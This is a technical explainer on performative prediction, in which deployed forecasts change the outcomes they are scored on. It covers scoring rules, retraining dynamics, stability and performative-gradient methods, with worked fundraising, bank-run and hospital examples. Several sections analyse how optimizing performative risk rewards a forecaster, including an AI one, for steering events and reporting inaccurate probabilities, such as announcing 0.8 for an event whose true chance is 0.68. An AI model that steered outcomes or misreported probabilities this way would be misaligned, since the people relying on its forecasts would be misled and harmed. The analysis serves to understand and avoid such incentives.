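# Which training procedures optimize through the effects of a model's own predictions

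## Forecasts that change their outcomes, and the two ways to lower their loss

Performative prediction is prediction in a setting where the published prediction, or the deployed model, changes the data later used to judge it. A forecast about a share price, a traffic jam or a bank does this because people trade, drive or withdraw their savings in response, and their actions become part of the outcome. A weather forecast, by contrast, does not affect whether it rains. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that the name comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" is performative because it makes a promise rather than describing one.

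Published estimates of house prices can change the prices themselves. The American property site Zillow publishes an automated valuation, the Zestimate, for about 104 million homes, and sellers can look it up before they set a price. Zestimates and prices would be correlated even if Zestimates had no effect, so *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* (Fu, Jin and Liu, 2022) uses three occasions in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm and most Zestimates jumped for reasons unrelated to the market. In its data from Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh, a Zestimate 1% higher before listing raised the listing price by 0.733%. Once the home was on the market, a Zestimate 1% higher raised the sale price by 0.081% for a given listing price. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) compares homes that the Zestimate overvalued with similar homes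 that it undervalued. The overvalued homes listed 1.4% higher and, for a given listing price, sold for 1.2% more and four days sooner.

Zillow feeds listing and sale prices back into its model, so the Zestimate's effect on prices influences later estimates. In simulations by Fu and colleagues, a random error still died out because every effect in the chain was smaller than one. But some of the Zestimate's measured accuracy comes from its influence on prices. When a valuation is too high, the sale price moves toward it, which makes the error look smaller.

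General-purpose AI systems now forecast far more than house prices, and well enough for people to rely on their forecasts, which is when forecasts can affect outcomes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, though the comparison extrapolates from human forecasts that the institute last collected in 2024. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters still beat a team of the ten best bots, though the margin was not statistically significant.

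A model trained on outcomes it has influenced can lower its measured error by improving its predictions or by making the outcomes easier to predict. Which of these it learns to do depends on easily overlooked details of the training procedure, which a little mathematics helps identify.

### The outcome map and its fixed points

Economists raised this problem first. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast published with authority would change the activity it predicted and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and in parallel Herbert Simon, replied that a forecaster can account for the forecast's effect (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

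The outcome map f(p) gives the true probability of an event once the forecast p is public. A fixed point is a forecast that is accurate after its own effect is counted, so p = f(p). If f is continuous, it has at least one fixed point. Probabilities stay between 0 and 1, so the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal at p = 0 and ends on or below it at p = 1, which means it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

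The example used from here on is

f(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p.

In a hypothetical fundraising campaign, donors give more readily when they expect it to reach its goal. The campaign succeeds 36% of the time if the forecaster announces a 0% chance of success, and 76% of the time if the forecaster announces 100%. Every ten points added to the forecast add four points to the true probability. A forecast p therefore matches the true probability when p = 0.36 + 0.4p, and the only such fixed point is p = 0.6. A slope that stays below 1 in absolute value, like the 0.4 here, guarantees that there is exactly one fixed point.

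Steeper maps can have several fixed points. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts the probability of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The map from the forecast to the resulting probability of a run has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Any of these three forecasts would be perfectly accurate, but a run is much more likely if the AI forecasts 0.9 than if it forecasts 0.1.

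### Scoring a forecast that moves its target

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast and an outcome, and people use these numbers to pay forecasters and train models. Squared error, for example, is (y − p)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. If the event has a fixed probability q, the expected squared error is lowest only at p = q. A scoring rule is strictly proper if its expected value is best only when the forecast equals the true probability, whatever that probability is. Squared error is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is called cross-entropy when used to pretrain language models.

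All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect q. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper in which McCarthy states this assumption explicitly; most work on scoring rules leaves it unstated.

Without that assumption, the expected score of p becomes an average over outcomes that p has already shifted. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call the resulting quantity performative risk: the expected loss of a model on the data its own deployment produces. For one event and squared error it is

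R(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²,

and for the running example this works out to

R(p) = 0.36 − 0.32p + 0.2p².

The accurate forecast, 0.6, has a performative risk of 0.24. The parabola reaches its minimum, 0.232, at p = 0.8. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is called the performative optimum. Here it is inaccurate, because the event happens with probability 0.68 when the forecaster announces 0.8.

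We can see where the gain comes from by splitting the expected squared error, as Boeken and colleagues do, into the squared inaccuracy of the forecast and the variance of the outcome.

| Forecast p | True probability f(p) | Squared inaccuracy | Outcome variance | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.0036 | 0.2464 | 0.250 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.2400 | 0.240 |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.0036 | 0.2304 | 0.234 |
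| 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.0144 | 0.2176 | 0.232 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.0324 | 0.2016 | 0.234 |
| 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.0576 | 0.1824 | 0.240 |

An event with probability 0.68 is less uncertain than one with probability 0.6, and the drop in variance outweighs the penalty for the forecast's error of 0.12. In the last row, a forecaster who announces certainty about an event that fails to happen 24% of the time scores exactly as well as one who announces the accurate 0.6. Every forecast between 0.6 and 1 scores better than either.

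Perdomo and colleagues define performative stability as well as the optimum. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. For a single forecast under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. If the outcome occurs with probability f(p) when the forecast is p, the best forecast for that outcome is f(p), so p is stable only when f(p) = p.

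This test fails at 0.8. An analyst who sees from the forecaster's record that the event happens 68% of the time corrects the forecast to 0.68, which cuts the error on that record from 0.232 to 0.2176. Once the new forecast is public, though, the true probability falls to 0.632 and the error rises to about 0.235, higher than before the correction. The analyst could not have predicted this from the record, which contains only outcomes under a forecast of 0.8. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that, in general, data from a model's own deployment are enough to check that it is stable, but checking that it is optimal requires knowing how every alternative model would perform on the data that its own deployment would produce.

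### The accuracy term and the influence term

The forecast enters R(p) in two places, once in the loss and once inside f. Differentiating therefore gives two terms:

R′(p) = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The accuracy term, 2(p − f(p)), comes from changing the forecast while holding the outcome distribution fixed. It is zero exactly at a fixed point. The influence term, f′(p)(1 − 2p), comes from the forecast's effect on the outcome distribution. The factor f′(p) is the rate at which the event's probability changes with the forecast, and 1 − 2p is the loss when the event happens, (1 − p)², minus the loss when it does not, p².

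At p = 0.6 the accuracy term is 0. The loss is 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not, a difference of −0.2. The event's probability changes by 0.4 for each unit change in the forecast, so the influence term is 0.4 × −0.2 = −0.08. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the loss, even though it moves the forecast away from the event's actual probability. This continues until p = 0.8, where an accuracy term of 0.24 cancels an influence term of −0.24.

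Under squared error, the incentive is always to make the outcome that the forecast already favors more likely, whether or not that outcome is welcome, because this makes it easier to predict. This also applies to self-defeating forecasts. Suppose a navigation app's warning of a jam sends drivers elsewhere, so that f(p) = 0.9 − 0.5p. The accurate forecast is again 0.6, but the forecast with the lowest expected loss is 0.575, which gives a true probability of 0.6125. The app therefore has a small incentive to cause traffic, since it scores best by slightly understating the chance of a jam, which keeps more cars on the road and makes the jam more likely.

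Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two routes to a low loss learning and steering, and separate them without calculus. They take the new forecast's loss on outcomes under the current forecast, then add the change in loss when outcomes respond to the new forecast. In the running example, moving from 0.6 to 0.8 raises the loss on the old outcomes from 0.24 to 0.28, so the move fails as learning. The response of outcomes to the new forecast then lowers the loss by 0.048, to 0.232.

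A small increase in a forecast's influence on the outcome can sharply widen the gap between the accurate forecast and the optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin that, for one value of its input feature, lands heads with probability ½ + μ + εθ when the forecast is ½ + θ. The accurate, or stable, forecast has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The running example is this coin with μ = 0.06 and ε = 0.4. With no influence, both forecasts are 0.56. Raising ε from 0.4 to 0.44 moves the stable forecast only from 0.6 to about 0.607, but it moves the optimal forecast from 0.8 to 1.

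### Why a better scoring rule does not solve it

This problem can arise under any strictly proper scoring rule, not just squared error. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any such rule and any point strictly between 0 and 1, some outcome map has that point as its only fixed point, yet another forecast scores better under that map.

The proof starts with the case f(p) = p, where every forecast is accurate. Any strictly proper rule scores some accurate forecasts above others. Under squared error, for example, an accurate forecast of p has an expected loss of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or 1. So some accurate forecast p′ scores better than the chosen point p\*. The next step changes f slightly, moving each f(p) a little toward p\*, which leaves p\* as the only fixed point. The expected score changes continuously with the size of this shift, so if the shift is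 small enough, p′ still scores better than p\*, although it is no longer quite accurate.

Such maps are the normal case. At a fixed point the accuracy term is zero, so a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the influence term is also zero there. For squared error, this happens only if the map is flat at that point or the fixed point is exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a smooth outcome map drawn at random, under mild conditions on the draw, the probability of such a coincidence is zero.

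They also bound the damage. In general the inaccuracy of an optimal forecast is at most the strength of the influence times a ratio that depends on the scoring rule: how steeply the score of an accurate forecast climbs toward more extreme probabilities, divided by how sharply the rule punishes a misreport. For squared error and a yes-or-no event, with L as the largest slope of f, this becomes

|p − f(p)| ≤ L · |p − ½| ≤ L/2,

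and if L is below 1, the optimal forecast lies within L/(1 − L) · |p − ½| of the fixed point. The running example meets both limits exactly: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 is the inaccuracy at 0.8, and 0.4/0.6 × 0.3 = 0.2 is the distance from 0.6. The cruder limit L/2 is attainable as well. Keep the slope at 0.4 and move the fixed point to two thirds, and the best-scoring forecast is 1, for an event that then happens 80% of the time.

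With more outcomes, the results are similar but looser. Oesterheld and colleagues drew 1,000 random linear maps over five outcomes and found the optimal forecast for the 948 on which the computation finished. The Euclidean distance between the forecast and true probabilities averaged 0.100 and exceeded about 0.138 in a quarter of the cases. This shows that sizable errors can occur without specially constructed examples, but these random toy maps are not evidence of how strongly real forecasts affect events.

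For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows a limit on the slope of f can choose a scoring rule that makes the inaccuracy as small as desired. Under the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the score of an accurate forecast grows exponentially with the probability of the event. This rule penalizes misreports very unevenly. To hold the inaccuracy to 0.01 when L is 0.4, a small misreport near two thirds has to lower the expected score nearly 800 times as much as the same misreport near one half, so training on such a score would put little pressure on a model to get probabilities near one half right. Every rule that achieves the same precision has this defect, which grows exponentially as the tolerated error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, every proper scoring rule leaves some inaccuracy, which is roughly proportional to the forecast's influence when that influence is weak.

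Near-perfect accuracy would also mean that the scoring rule determines which of several fixed points is selected. In the bank example, the accurate forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected squared error, 0.09, so squared error does not favor a bank that probably survives over one that probably fails. The exponential rule favors whichever outcome its designer happened to label as the event. If that is the bank run, the best-scoring accurate forecast is the one that brings the run about.

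Later proposals change the scoring. Boeken and colleagues score forecasters on an estimate of their inaccuracy that excludes the outcome variance, and *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) puts several forecasters in a zero-sum contest.

### Two questions for any training procedure

The score and the outcome map determine the optimum, but whether a model ends up at 0.8, at 0.6 or somewhere else depends on how its developers train it. We can mostly work out where it ends up by answering two questions.

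Training can reward a model for changing outcomes only if the model's outputs affected the outcomes it learns from. If a model that values houses is trained on sales from before anyone had seen its valuations, those valuations could not have affected the prices, so no scoring rule can reward it for moving them. Once the model is public and its developers train it on new sales, the data reflect its influence on prices.

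Even when a model's outputs change its training data, the update may not credit them with that change. As Oesterheld and colleagues stress, this depends largely on what exactly the procedure differentiates. Suppose two procedures both publish 0.6 in the running example and learn from what follows. The first nudges the forecast toward each outcome as it arrives. It treats y as given, so the slope of its loss is 2(p − y), which averages to 2(p − f(p)). This is the accuracy term alone, and it is zero at 0.6, so on average the forecast stays there. A stop-gradient, which is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant when differentiating, has the same effect. The second procedure publishes 0.6 on some occasions and 0.7 on others and compares the average losses. It moves toward 0.7 because the average loss is 0.234 there and 0.240 at 0.6.

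## Repeated supervised retraining and the stable points it reaches

When a deployed model's predictions go out of date, developers usually fit it again on newer data. If the model influences those data, each round of retraining changes what the next round learns from. Perdomo and colleagues study an idealized version of this practice, which they call repeated risk minimization. Developers publish a model, collect the outcomes that follow, replace the model with whichever one has the lowest average loss on those outcomes, and publish the replacement. In symbols,

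θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ),

where θ stands for a model's parameters, ℓ for the loss, and D(θₜ) for the distribution of the data once θₜ is public. Only θ varies in the search. The data come from the old model whichever candidate is under test, so a candidate gets no credit for the more predictable data it would produce if it were public itself.

For a single forecast under squared error, retraining moves the forecast to the observed frequency, so pₜ₊₁ = f(pₜ). In the fundraising example, a forecaster who starts at 0.2 sees 44% of campaigns succeed and moves to 0.44. The new forecast raises the success rate to 53.6%, so the forecaster moves to 0.536, and with further retraining the forecasts approach 0.6. Each round reduces the distance to 0.6 to 40% of its previous value, because the slope of f is 0.4.

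Repeated gradient descent takes one step downhill where repeated risk minimization refits completely:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η E[∇ℓ(z; θₜ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ),

where η is the step size. For the single forecast this becomes pₜ₊₁ = pₜ − 2η(pₜ − f(pₜ)), which is η times the accuracy term and nothing else. The influence term contains the slope f′, and no slope of f appears in the update. A step size of ½ reproduces full retraining, and ¼ moves the forecast halfway to the observed frequency.

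| Round | Full retraining from 0.2 | Half steps from 0.2 | Full retraining from 0.8 | Performative risk, starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0.2320 |
| 1 | 0.440 | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.2349 |
| 2 | 0.536 | 0.404 | 0.632 | 0.2376 |
| 3 | 0.574 | 0.463 | 0.613 | 0.2390 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.504 | 0.605 | 0.2396 |

The last two columns continue the example from the previous section, in which the analyst corrects the optimal forecast. The performative risk rises in every round. A procedure that also followed the influence term would have stayed at 0.8.

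Developers do not know f(p), so they use stochastic gradient descent, which updates on individual outcomes y by moving p to p − 2η(p − y). On average, this update also follows only the accuracy term, because each recorded y is a constant in the derivative, as it would be under a stop-gradient.

### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges when a model's influence on its data is weak compared with the curvature of the loss. Their theorem uses three constants. The sensitivity ε means that changing the parameters by a distance d shifts the data distribution by at most εd. They measure this shift by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. The strong convexity γ is a lower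 bound on the curvature of the loss in every direction.

If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and repeated risk minimization converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. This is because when two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients in the next refit differ by at most βεd. The loss has curvature of at least γ, so its minimum moves by at most βεd/γ, which is less than d. Repeated gradient descent also converges if its steps are small enough.

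For a single forecast under squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is the largest slope of f. So the ratio in the running example is 0.4, which is also the factor by which the distance to 0.6 shrinks each round. Starting from 0.2, the forecast comes within 0.01 of the stable point after five rounds, while the theorem's bound is seven.

Retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is not met. Take a loss of yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and suppose the outcome y is always εθ, with ε positive. This loss is a straight line in θ, so it has no curvature. A model with θ = 0.1 produces a positive y, for which the best θ is −1. That model produces a negative y, for which the best θ is 1, so retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is. In ordinary supervised learning, a lack of curvature mostly just slows training.

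Retraining can settle even beyond the theorem's limit, though. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a default-risk model on 18,357 loan applicants, who respond to each version by adjusting features such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change these features only a little, but failed to settle when they could change them a lot. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues used the same simulator with a sensitivity of 100, about ten thousand times the theorem's limit there, and still found a stable model by retraining until the model stopped changing.

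Perdomo and colleagues also show that a stable model can lie at most 2Lε/γ from an optimal one, where L is the most the loss can change per unit change in the data. In the running example the bound is 0.4, twice the actual distance between 0.6 and 0.8.

Sometimes the stable and optimal models coincide. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe a navigation app that forecasts the length of a trip, where a longer forecast keeps some drivers off the road. Suppose that rain would add ten minutes if the forecast had no effect, and that each extra minute in the forecast shortens the trip by a quarter of a minute. The stable and optimal forecasts then both add eight minutes for rain. The forecast changes the trip's length without making it less variable, so the model gains nothing by steering the outcome. A forecast of a yes-or-no event is different, because any change in the event's probability also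 changes its variance, except a swap between p and 1 − p.

### Updating on one outcome at a time

Developers who learn from a stream of outcomes must decide how often to publish the updated model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare two schedules. Under greedy deployment, developers publish the model after every update. Under lazy deployment, they keep the same model public while they collect data and make many updates, then publish the result. The intervals between releases grow longer over time.

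Both schedules converge to the stable model when εβ/γ is below 1. Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to it falls in proportion to 1/k after k releases. This is the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent, but with the curvature γ reduced to γ − εβ, so a model's influence on its data slows learning as a flatter loss would. Lazy deployment needs fewer releases but more data. If the number of outcomes between releases grows as the square of the release number, lazy deployment takes on the order of 100 releases to reach an expected squared distance of 0.0001, compared with 10,000 under greedy deployment, but it uses roughly a hundred times as many outcomes. In the simulations, greedy deployment did better when influence was weak and lazy deployment when it was strong.

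The schedule affects how fast the model learns and how many resources training uses, but not what the updates reward, because under either schedule every gradient treats the recorded outcome as fixed. Publishing more often exposes the model to its own influence sooner, but the updates still don't reward it for that influence.

### Overshooting, thresholds and hard problems

Some forecasts provoke a response that makes them wrong. For example, hospitals predict which patients will soon be readmitted, and Fybish and Susnjak (2025) point out in *When Predictions Shape Reality* that a high-risk prediction can trigger follow-up care that prevents the readmission. Suppose the response is so strong that a forecast of p leads to a readmission rate of f(p) = 1.25 − 1.5p, cut off at 0 and 1. The only fixed point is 0.5, but full retraining from 0.6 gives 0.35, 0.725, 0.1625 and 1, then keeps alternating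 between 0 and 1. After a forecast of 1, every patient gets follow-up care and none is readmitted, so the retrained model forecasts 0. The hospital then provides no follow-up care and every patient is readmitted, which returns the forecast to 1.

Full retraining fails here only because it overshoots, so smaller steps fix the problem. If each update moves the forecast a fifth of the way toward the observed frequency, a forecast that starts at 0.6 moves to 0.55, 0.525, and 0.5125, and settles at 0.5.

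No step size helps when the influence is strong and runs in the other direction, so that a higher forecast raises the frequency. With f(p) = 1.5p − 0.25, again cut off at 0 and 1, the forecast 0.5 is still a fixed point, but a forecast slightly above it produces an even higher frequency. Steps of any size then move the forecast up to 1, or down to 0 if it starts just below 0.5. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that gradient descent is guaranteed to converge only when the sensitivity is below γ/β, the same limit as for full retraining. Above that limit, there are always problems, like this one, on which gradient descent can miss a given stable point whatever its step sizes.

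There may also be no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the event never happens if the forecast is ½ or more and always happens if it is lower. The outcome map jumps from 1 to 0 at ½, so no forecast is accurate, and full retraining alternates between 0 and 1. Jumps like this occur wherever people act on a cutoff. For instance, public schools in Wisconsin assign support to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the graduation rate jumps there.

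Even when a stable model exists, finding it can take an infeasible amount of computation. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a stable model is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is slightly above 1. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known efficient general method for finding it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. A PPAD-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class.

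Finding a stable point can be hard even with a quadratic loss and data that respond linearly to the model, as in the running example but with many parameters. If developers want the stability condition to hold to within 0.001, the problem is already PPAD-hard at a ratio of about 1.07. Anagnostides and colleagues also found efficient algorithms for ratios above 1 by a much smaller margin, so the change from easy to hard is abrupt. With one forecast and a continuous map, developers can find a stable point easily by checking whether the event happens more or less often than forecast and halving the range of candidates each time.

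Developers could also penalize large parameters, which increases γ and can bring the ratio below 1. But Anagnostides and colleagues note that a penalty strong enough to do this can remove the stable models that were worth finding.

### Stable mixtures of past models

These obstacles all concern a single stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid them by letting developers choose at random among the models they have trained. The paper calls a mixture of models performatively stable if no single model has a lower expected loss than the mixture on the data that the mixture produces.

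Their result relies on external regret. Suppose that an algorithm publishes one model per round for T rounds. Its external regret is the total loss of those models minus the total loss that the best single model, chosen with hindsight, would have had on the same data. Regret measured against performative risk instead evaluates the comparison model on the data that it would have produced. A no-regret algorithm has sublinear external regret, which grows more slowly than T, so the average per round shrinks toward zero.

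Farina and Perdomo proved that running any deterministic no-regret algorithm with a bounded loss, then choosing one of its T models uniformly at random, gives a mixture that is stable to within the average regret. This holds for every outcome map, including those that have jumps or in which predictions influence outcomes very strongly.

The proof compares the deployed model θₜ with any rival model θ\* by measuring how much more loss θₜ has in each round, both on the actual outcome zₜ and in expectation over D(θₜ). By the definition of regret, the average excess on the actual outcomes is at most the average regret. The expected excess can differ from the actual excess in any particular round, but only by chance. The algorithm chose θₜ before zₜ was drawn from D(θₜ), so the difference has an average of zero whatever happened in earlier rounds. The running total of these differences is a martingale,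 and its expected value stays at zero. Averaged over rounds, the expected excess over any rival is therefore no larger than the average regret.

The argument makes no use of how D depends on θ. No-regret algorithms have to work even against an adversary who sees each model before choosing the data that will test it, and a population that reacts to a forecast is no harder to handle than that adversary.

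The rate depends on the loss. For convex losses with bounded gradients, T rounds of ordinary online gradient descent give a mixture that is stable to within a constant times 1/√T. For strongly convex losses, the gap falls to a constant times (1 + log T)/T, and retraining on the whole history of outcomes also achieves this. For squared error on a single forecast, the constant is 1, so the gap is below 0.008 after 1,000 rounds. The squared loss of a linear regression and the log loss of a logistic regression are not strongly convex for each data point, so the earlier convergence theorem does not cover them. A different algorithm, the online Newton step, still gives a rate of about d log T/T for these losses, where d is the number of parameters.

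In the threshold example, retraining leads to a stable mixture of forecasts when it uses the whole history. Retraining on the latest outcome alone gives forecasts that alternate between 0 and 1, each completely wrong, with a squared error of 1. A constant forecast of ½ would have had an error of 0.25 on the same outcomes, so the mixture of these forecasts is not stable. If the forecaster instead announces the average of all past outcomes, then after a first forecast above ½ the event fails to happen, and the next forecasts are 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½, approaching ½ from below. Half of the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so no constant forecast can beat an error of 0.25. The average error approaches that value, so the mixture becomes stable. In this example, the mixture also approaches the performative optimum.

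Yet no single forecast in that mixture is accurate. The event does not happen when the forecaster announces ½, and it does happen when the forecaster announces anything lower, so anyone who knew which forecast was public could predict every outcome perfectly. The mixture still counts as stable because the definition requires only that no fixed model, making the same forecast in every round, would improve on it. People who receive any one of a stable mixture's forecasts may therefore still receive a bad one. The individual models are not stable on their own. If developers published the ⅓ forecast permanently and retrained on the results, they would move straight to 1.

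Oesterheld and colleagues proved that a forecaster's regret is sublinear exactly when the total prediction error is sublinear. External regret, which compares the forecaster with the best constant forecast, is sublinear in the threshold example even though every forecast is off by about one half or more. Their equivalence therefore requires a stricter benchmark, such as the best forecast for each round. On the same outcomes, the expected squared error of pₜ is (pₜ − f(pₜ))² higher than that of f(pₜ), so this stricter regret is the sum of the squared inaccuracies. It grows more slowly than the number of rounds exactly when the average inaccuracy goes to zero. A forecaster can achieve this in the running example, where every forecast close to 0.6 is nearly accurate, but not in the threshold example, where no accurate forecast exists.

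These mixtures may need too many releases to be practical. A large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number of releases to roughly d log(1/a), where a is the tolerated gap. Making the gap ten times smaller then adds a fixed number of releases, whereas online gradient descent on a convex loss would need a hundred times as many. The algorithm publishes a model, measures the average gradient on the data that follow, and uses it to rule out part of the remaining parameter space. At the end, it calculates each published model's weight in the mixture.

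The same paper shows that when εβ/γ is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in such a mixture produces a single stable model. This works even when εβ/γ is exactly 1, where full retraining can fail.

The algorithm needs a convex loss. Suppose the loss is 1 − (z − θ)², which falls as the model θ gets farther from the data z, and z always equals the deployed model. Every deployed model then has the worst possible loss on its own data, and for any mixture of deployed models, some fixed model does better by at least ¼. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the rates above do not cover neural networks trained in the usual way.

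Farina and Perdomo extend the regret argument to several forecasters whose models affect one another's data. Earlier convergence results required the sum of the forecasters' squared ratios to stay below 1. Six forecasters with a ratio of 0.4 each would meet that condition, but seven would not. Under the extended argument, if every forecaster runs a no-regret algorithm, the mixture over their joint history is stable for any number of forecasters.

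### Accurate, stable and still bad

A stable model can have a high loss. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) show that the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. They compare stable models to an echo chamber, where people hear their own opinions confirmed and don't learn how those opinions would fare elsewhere.

A small change to the running example produces such a case. Let f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. The only fixed point is 0.5, and retraining converges to it from any starting forecast because the slope is below 1. The performative risk is 0.25 − 0.2(p − 0.5)², which is highest at 0.5, where it is 0.25, and lowest at 0 and 1, where it is 0.2. Retraining from a forecast of 1 gives 0.8, 0.68, 0.608 and so on, and the loss rises at each step as the forecasts approach 0.5, the worst forecast available.

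Miller and colleagues found that the stable model can maximize the performative risk once εβ/γ exceeds ½. When the ratio is between ½ and 1, retraining is certain to converge but may converge to this maximum. In their construction, deploying a model θ always produces the data point εθ, and the performative risk is (γ/2 − εβ)‖θ‖². The stable model is θ = 0. If εβ is larger than γ/2, every other model has a lower risk, and the risk keeps falling as θ moves away from zero. The gap in risk between the stable model and the best one therefore grows without limit as larger θ are allowed.

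For a forecaster of yes-or-no events, however, high performative risk is not a sign of dishonesty. The stable forecast of 0.5 is accurate, and its loss is high because the event is maximally uncertain. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have a lower loss because they make the outcome more certain, but each is wrong by 0.2. Someone who wants accurate forecasts from a forecaster that doesn't steer events should prefer 0.5.

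More seriously, an accurate, stable forecast can keep a harmful outcome in place. Fybish and Susnjak describe hospital models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction. Retraining does not reward the model for causing deaths, since it follows only the accuracy term, but it does not correct the model either, because the records match the forecasts.

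If there are several stable points, the one retraining reaches depends on where it starts. In the bank example from the previous section, the fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Below 0.1, the true probability of a run is higher than the forecast. If the map from forecast to true probability also crosses the diagonal at each fixed point, small gradient steps move any forecast under 0.6 toward 0.1 and any forecast above 0.6 toward 0.9. A first forecast of 0.59 therefore leads to a bank that probably survives, and one of 0.61 to a bank that probably fails. Expected squared error is the same at 0.1 and 0.9, so the outcome depends on the initial model or on early data that pushed it to one side.

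A stable point may also move. The discussion so far assumes that the world changes only in response to the model, but donors also have more or less money from year to year. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) treat each round's data as a blend in which a share α comes from a source that the model cannot affect and that may drift, while the rest responds to the model as before. Each round then has its own stable point. Suppose that a quarter of the campaigns in the running example have donors who ignore the forecast, and that these campaigns succeed 60% of the time. The stable forecast is still 0.6. If their success rate jumps to 95%, the stable forecast rises to 0.725, and retraining moves the forecast toward it, from 0.6 to about 0.69 and then 0.71.

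Outside influences make convergence easier because only the share of the data that responds to the model can feed back into training. The ratio that must stay below 1 falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ, which is 0.3 in this case. However, retraining always lags behind the drift. Lee and Zrnic proved that the retrained models' total excess loss over each round's stable model is at most a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance the stable point travels.

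They tested this on a simulation built from the credit records of 30,000 people, some of whom adjusted their features in response to the lender's model. When the unresponsive group changed at random in every round, retraining did better the faster that group's share of the data shrank. When the group stayed the same throughout, retraining did worse the faster the group's share shrank, and it did best with no responsive applicants.

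## Performative-gradient and derivative-free methods that learn the influence

Retraining stops at 0.6 in the fundraising example because its updates never contain f′(p), the slope of the outcome map. Developers need that slope to find the performative optimum, 0.8, and they can't learn it from a single deployment. They have to try different forecasts or model how people respond.

### Estimating the slope from past forecasts

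*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduced performative gradient descent, which uses earlier deployments to estimate the influence term and adds that estimate to each step of repeated gradient descent. For example, a forecaster first predicts 0.2 and sees a success rate of 44%, then retrains, predicts 0.44 and sees a rate of 53.6%. Dividing the change in the rate by the change in the forecast, 0.096/0.24, gives a slope of 0.4.

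At 0.44 the accuracy term is −0.192 and the influence term is 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.048, so the full derivative is −0.144. With a step size of ½, ordinary retraining would move the forecast to 0.536, while performative gradient descent moves it to 0.512. The influence term makes the move smaller because it pushes the forecast down, toward failure, when the forecast is below one half, and up, toward success, when it is above. The forecasts pass 0.6 on the third step and come within 0.01 of 0.8 after 17 steps.

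For richer data, the method describes the distribution by a few summary quantities w, such as the average of each feature. It fits a linear relation between recent changes in the parameters and recent changes in w, which gives an estimate of dw/dθ. If the data have density p(z; w), the influence term is

E[ℓ(z; θ) (dw/dθ)ᵀ ∂ log p(z; w)/∂w],

which developers can estimate by averaging over the current data. They have to know the form of the density, though not how w depends on the model. For a yes-or-no event, w is the event's probability, and the formula reduces to f′(p)(1 − 2p). Policy gradients apply the same identity to a model's own sampled outputs.

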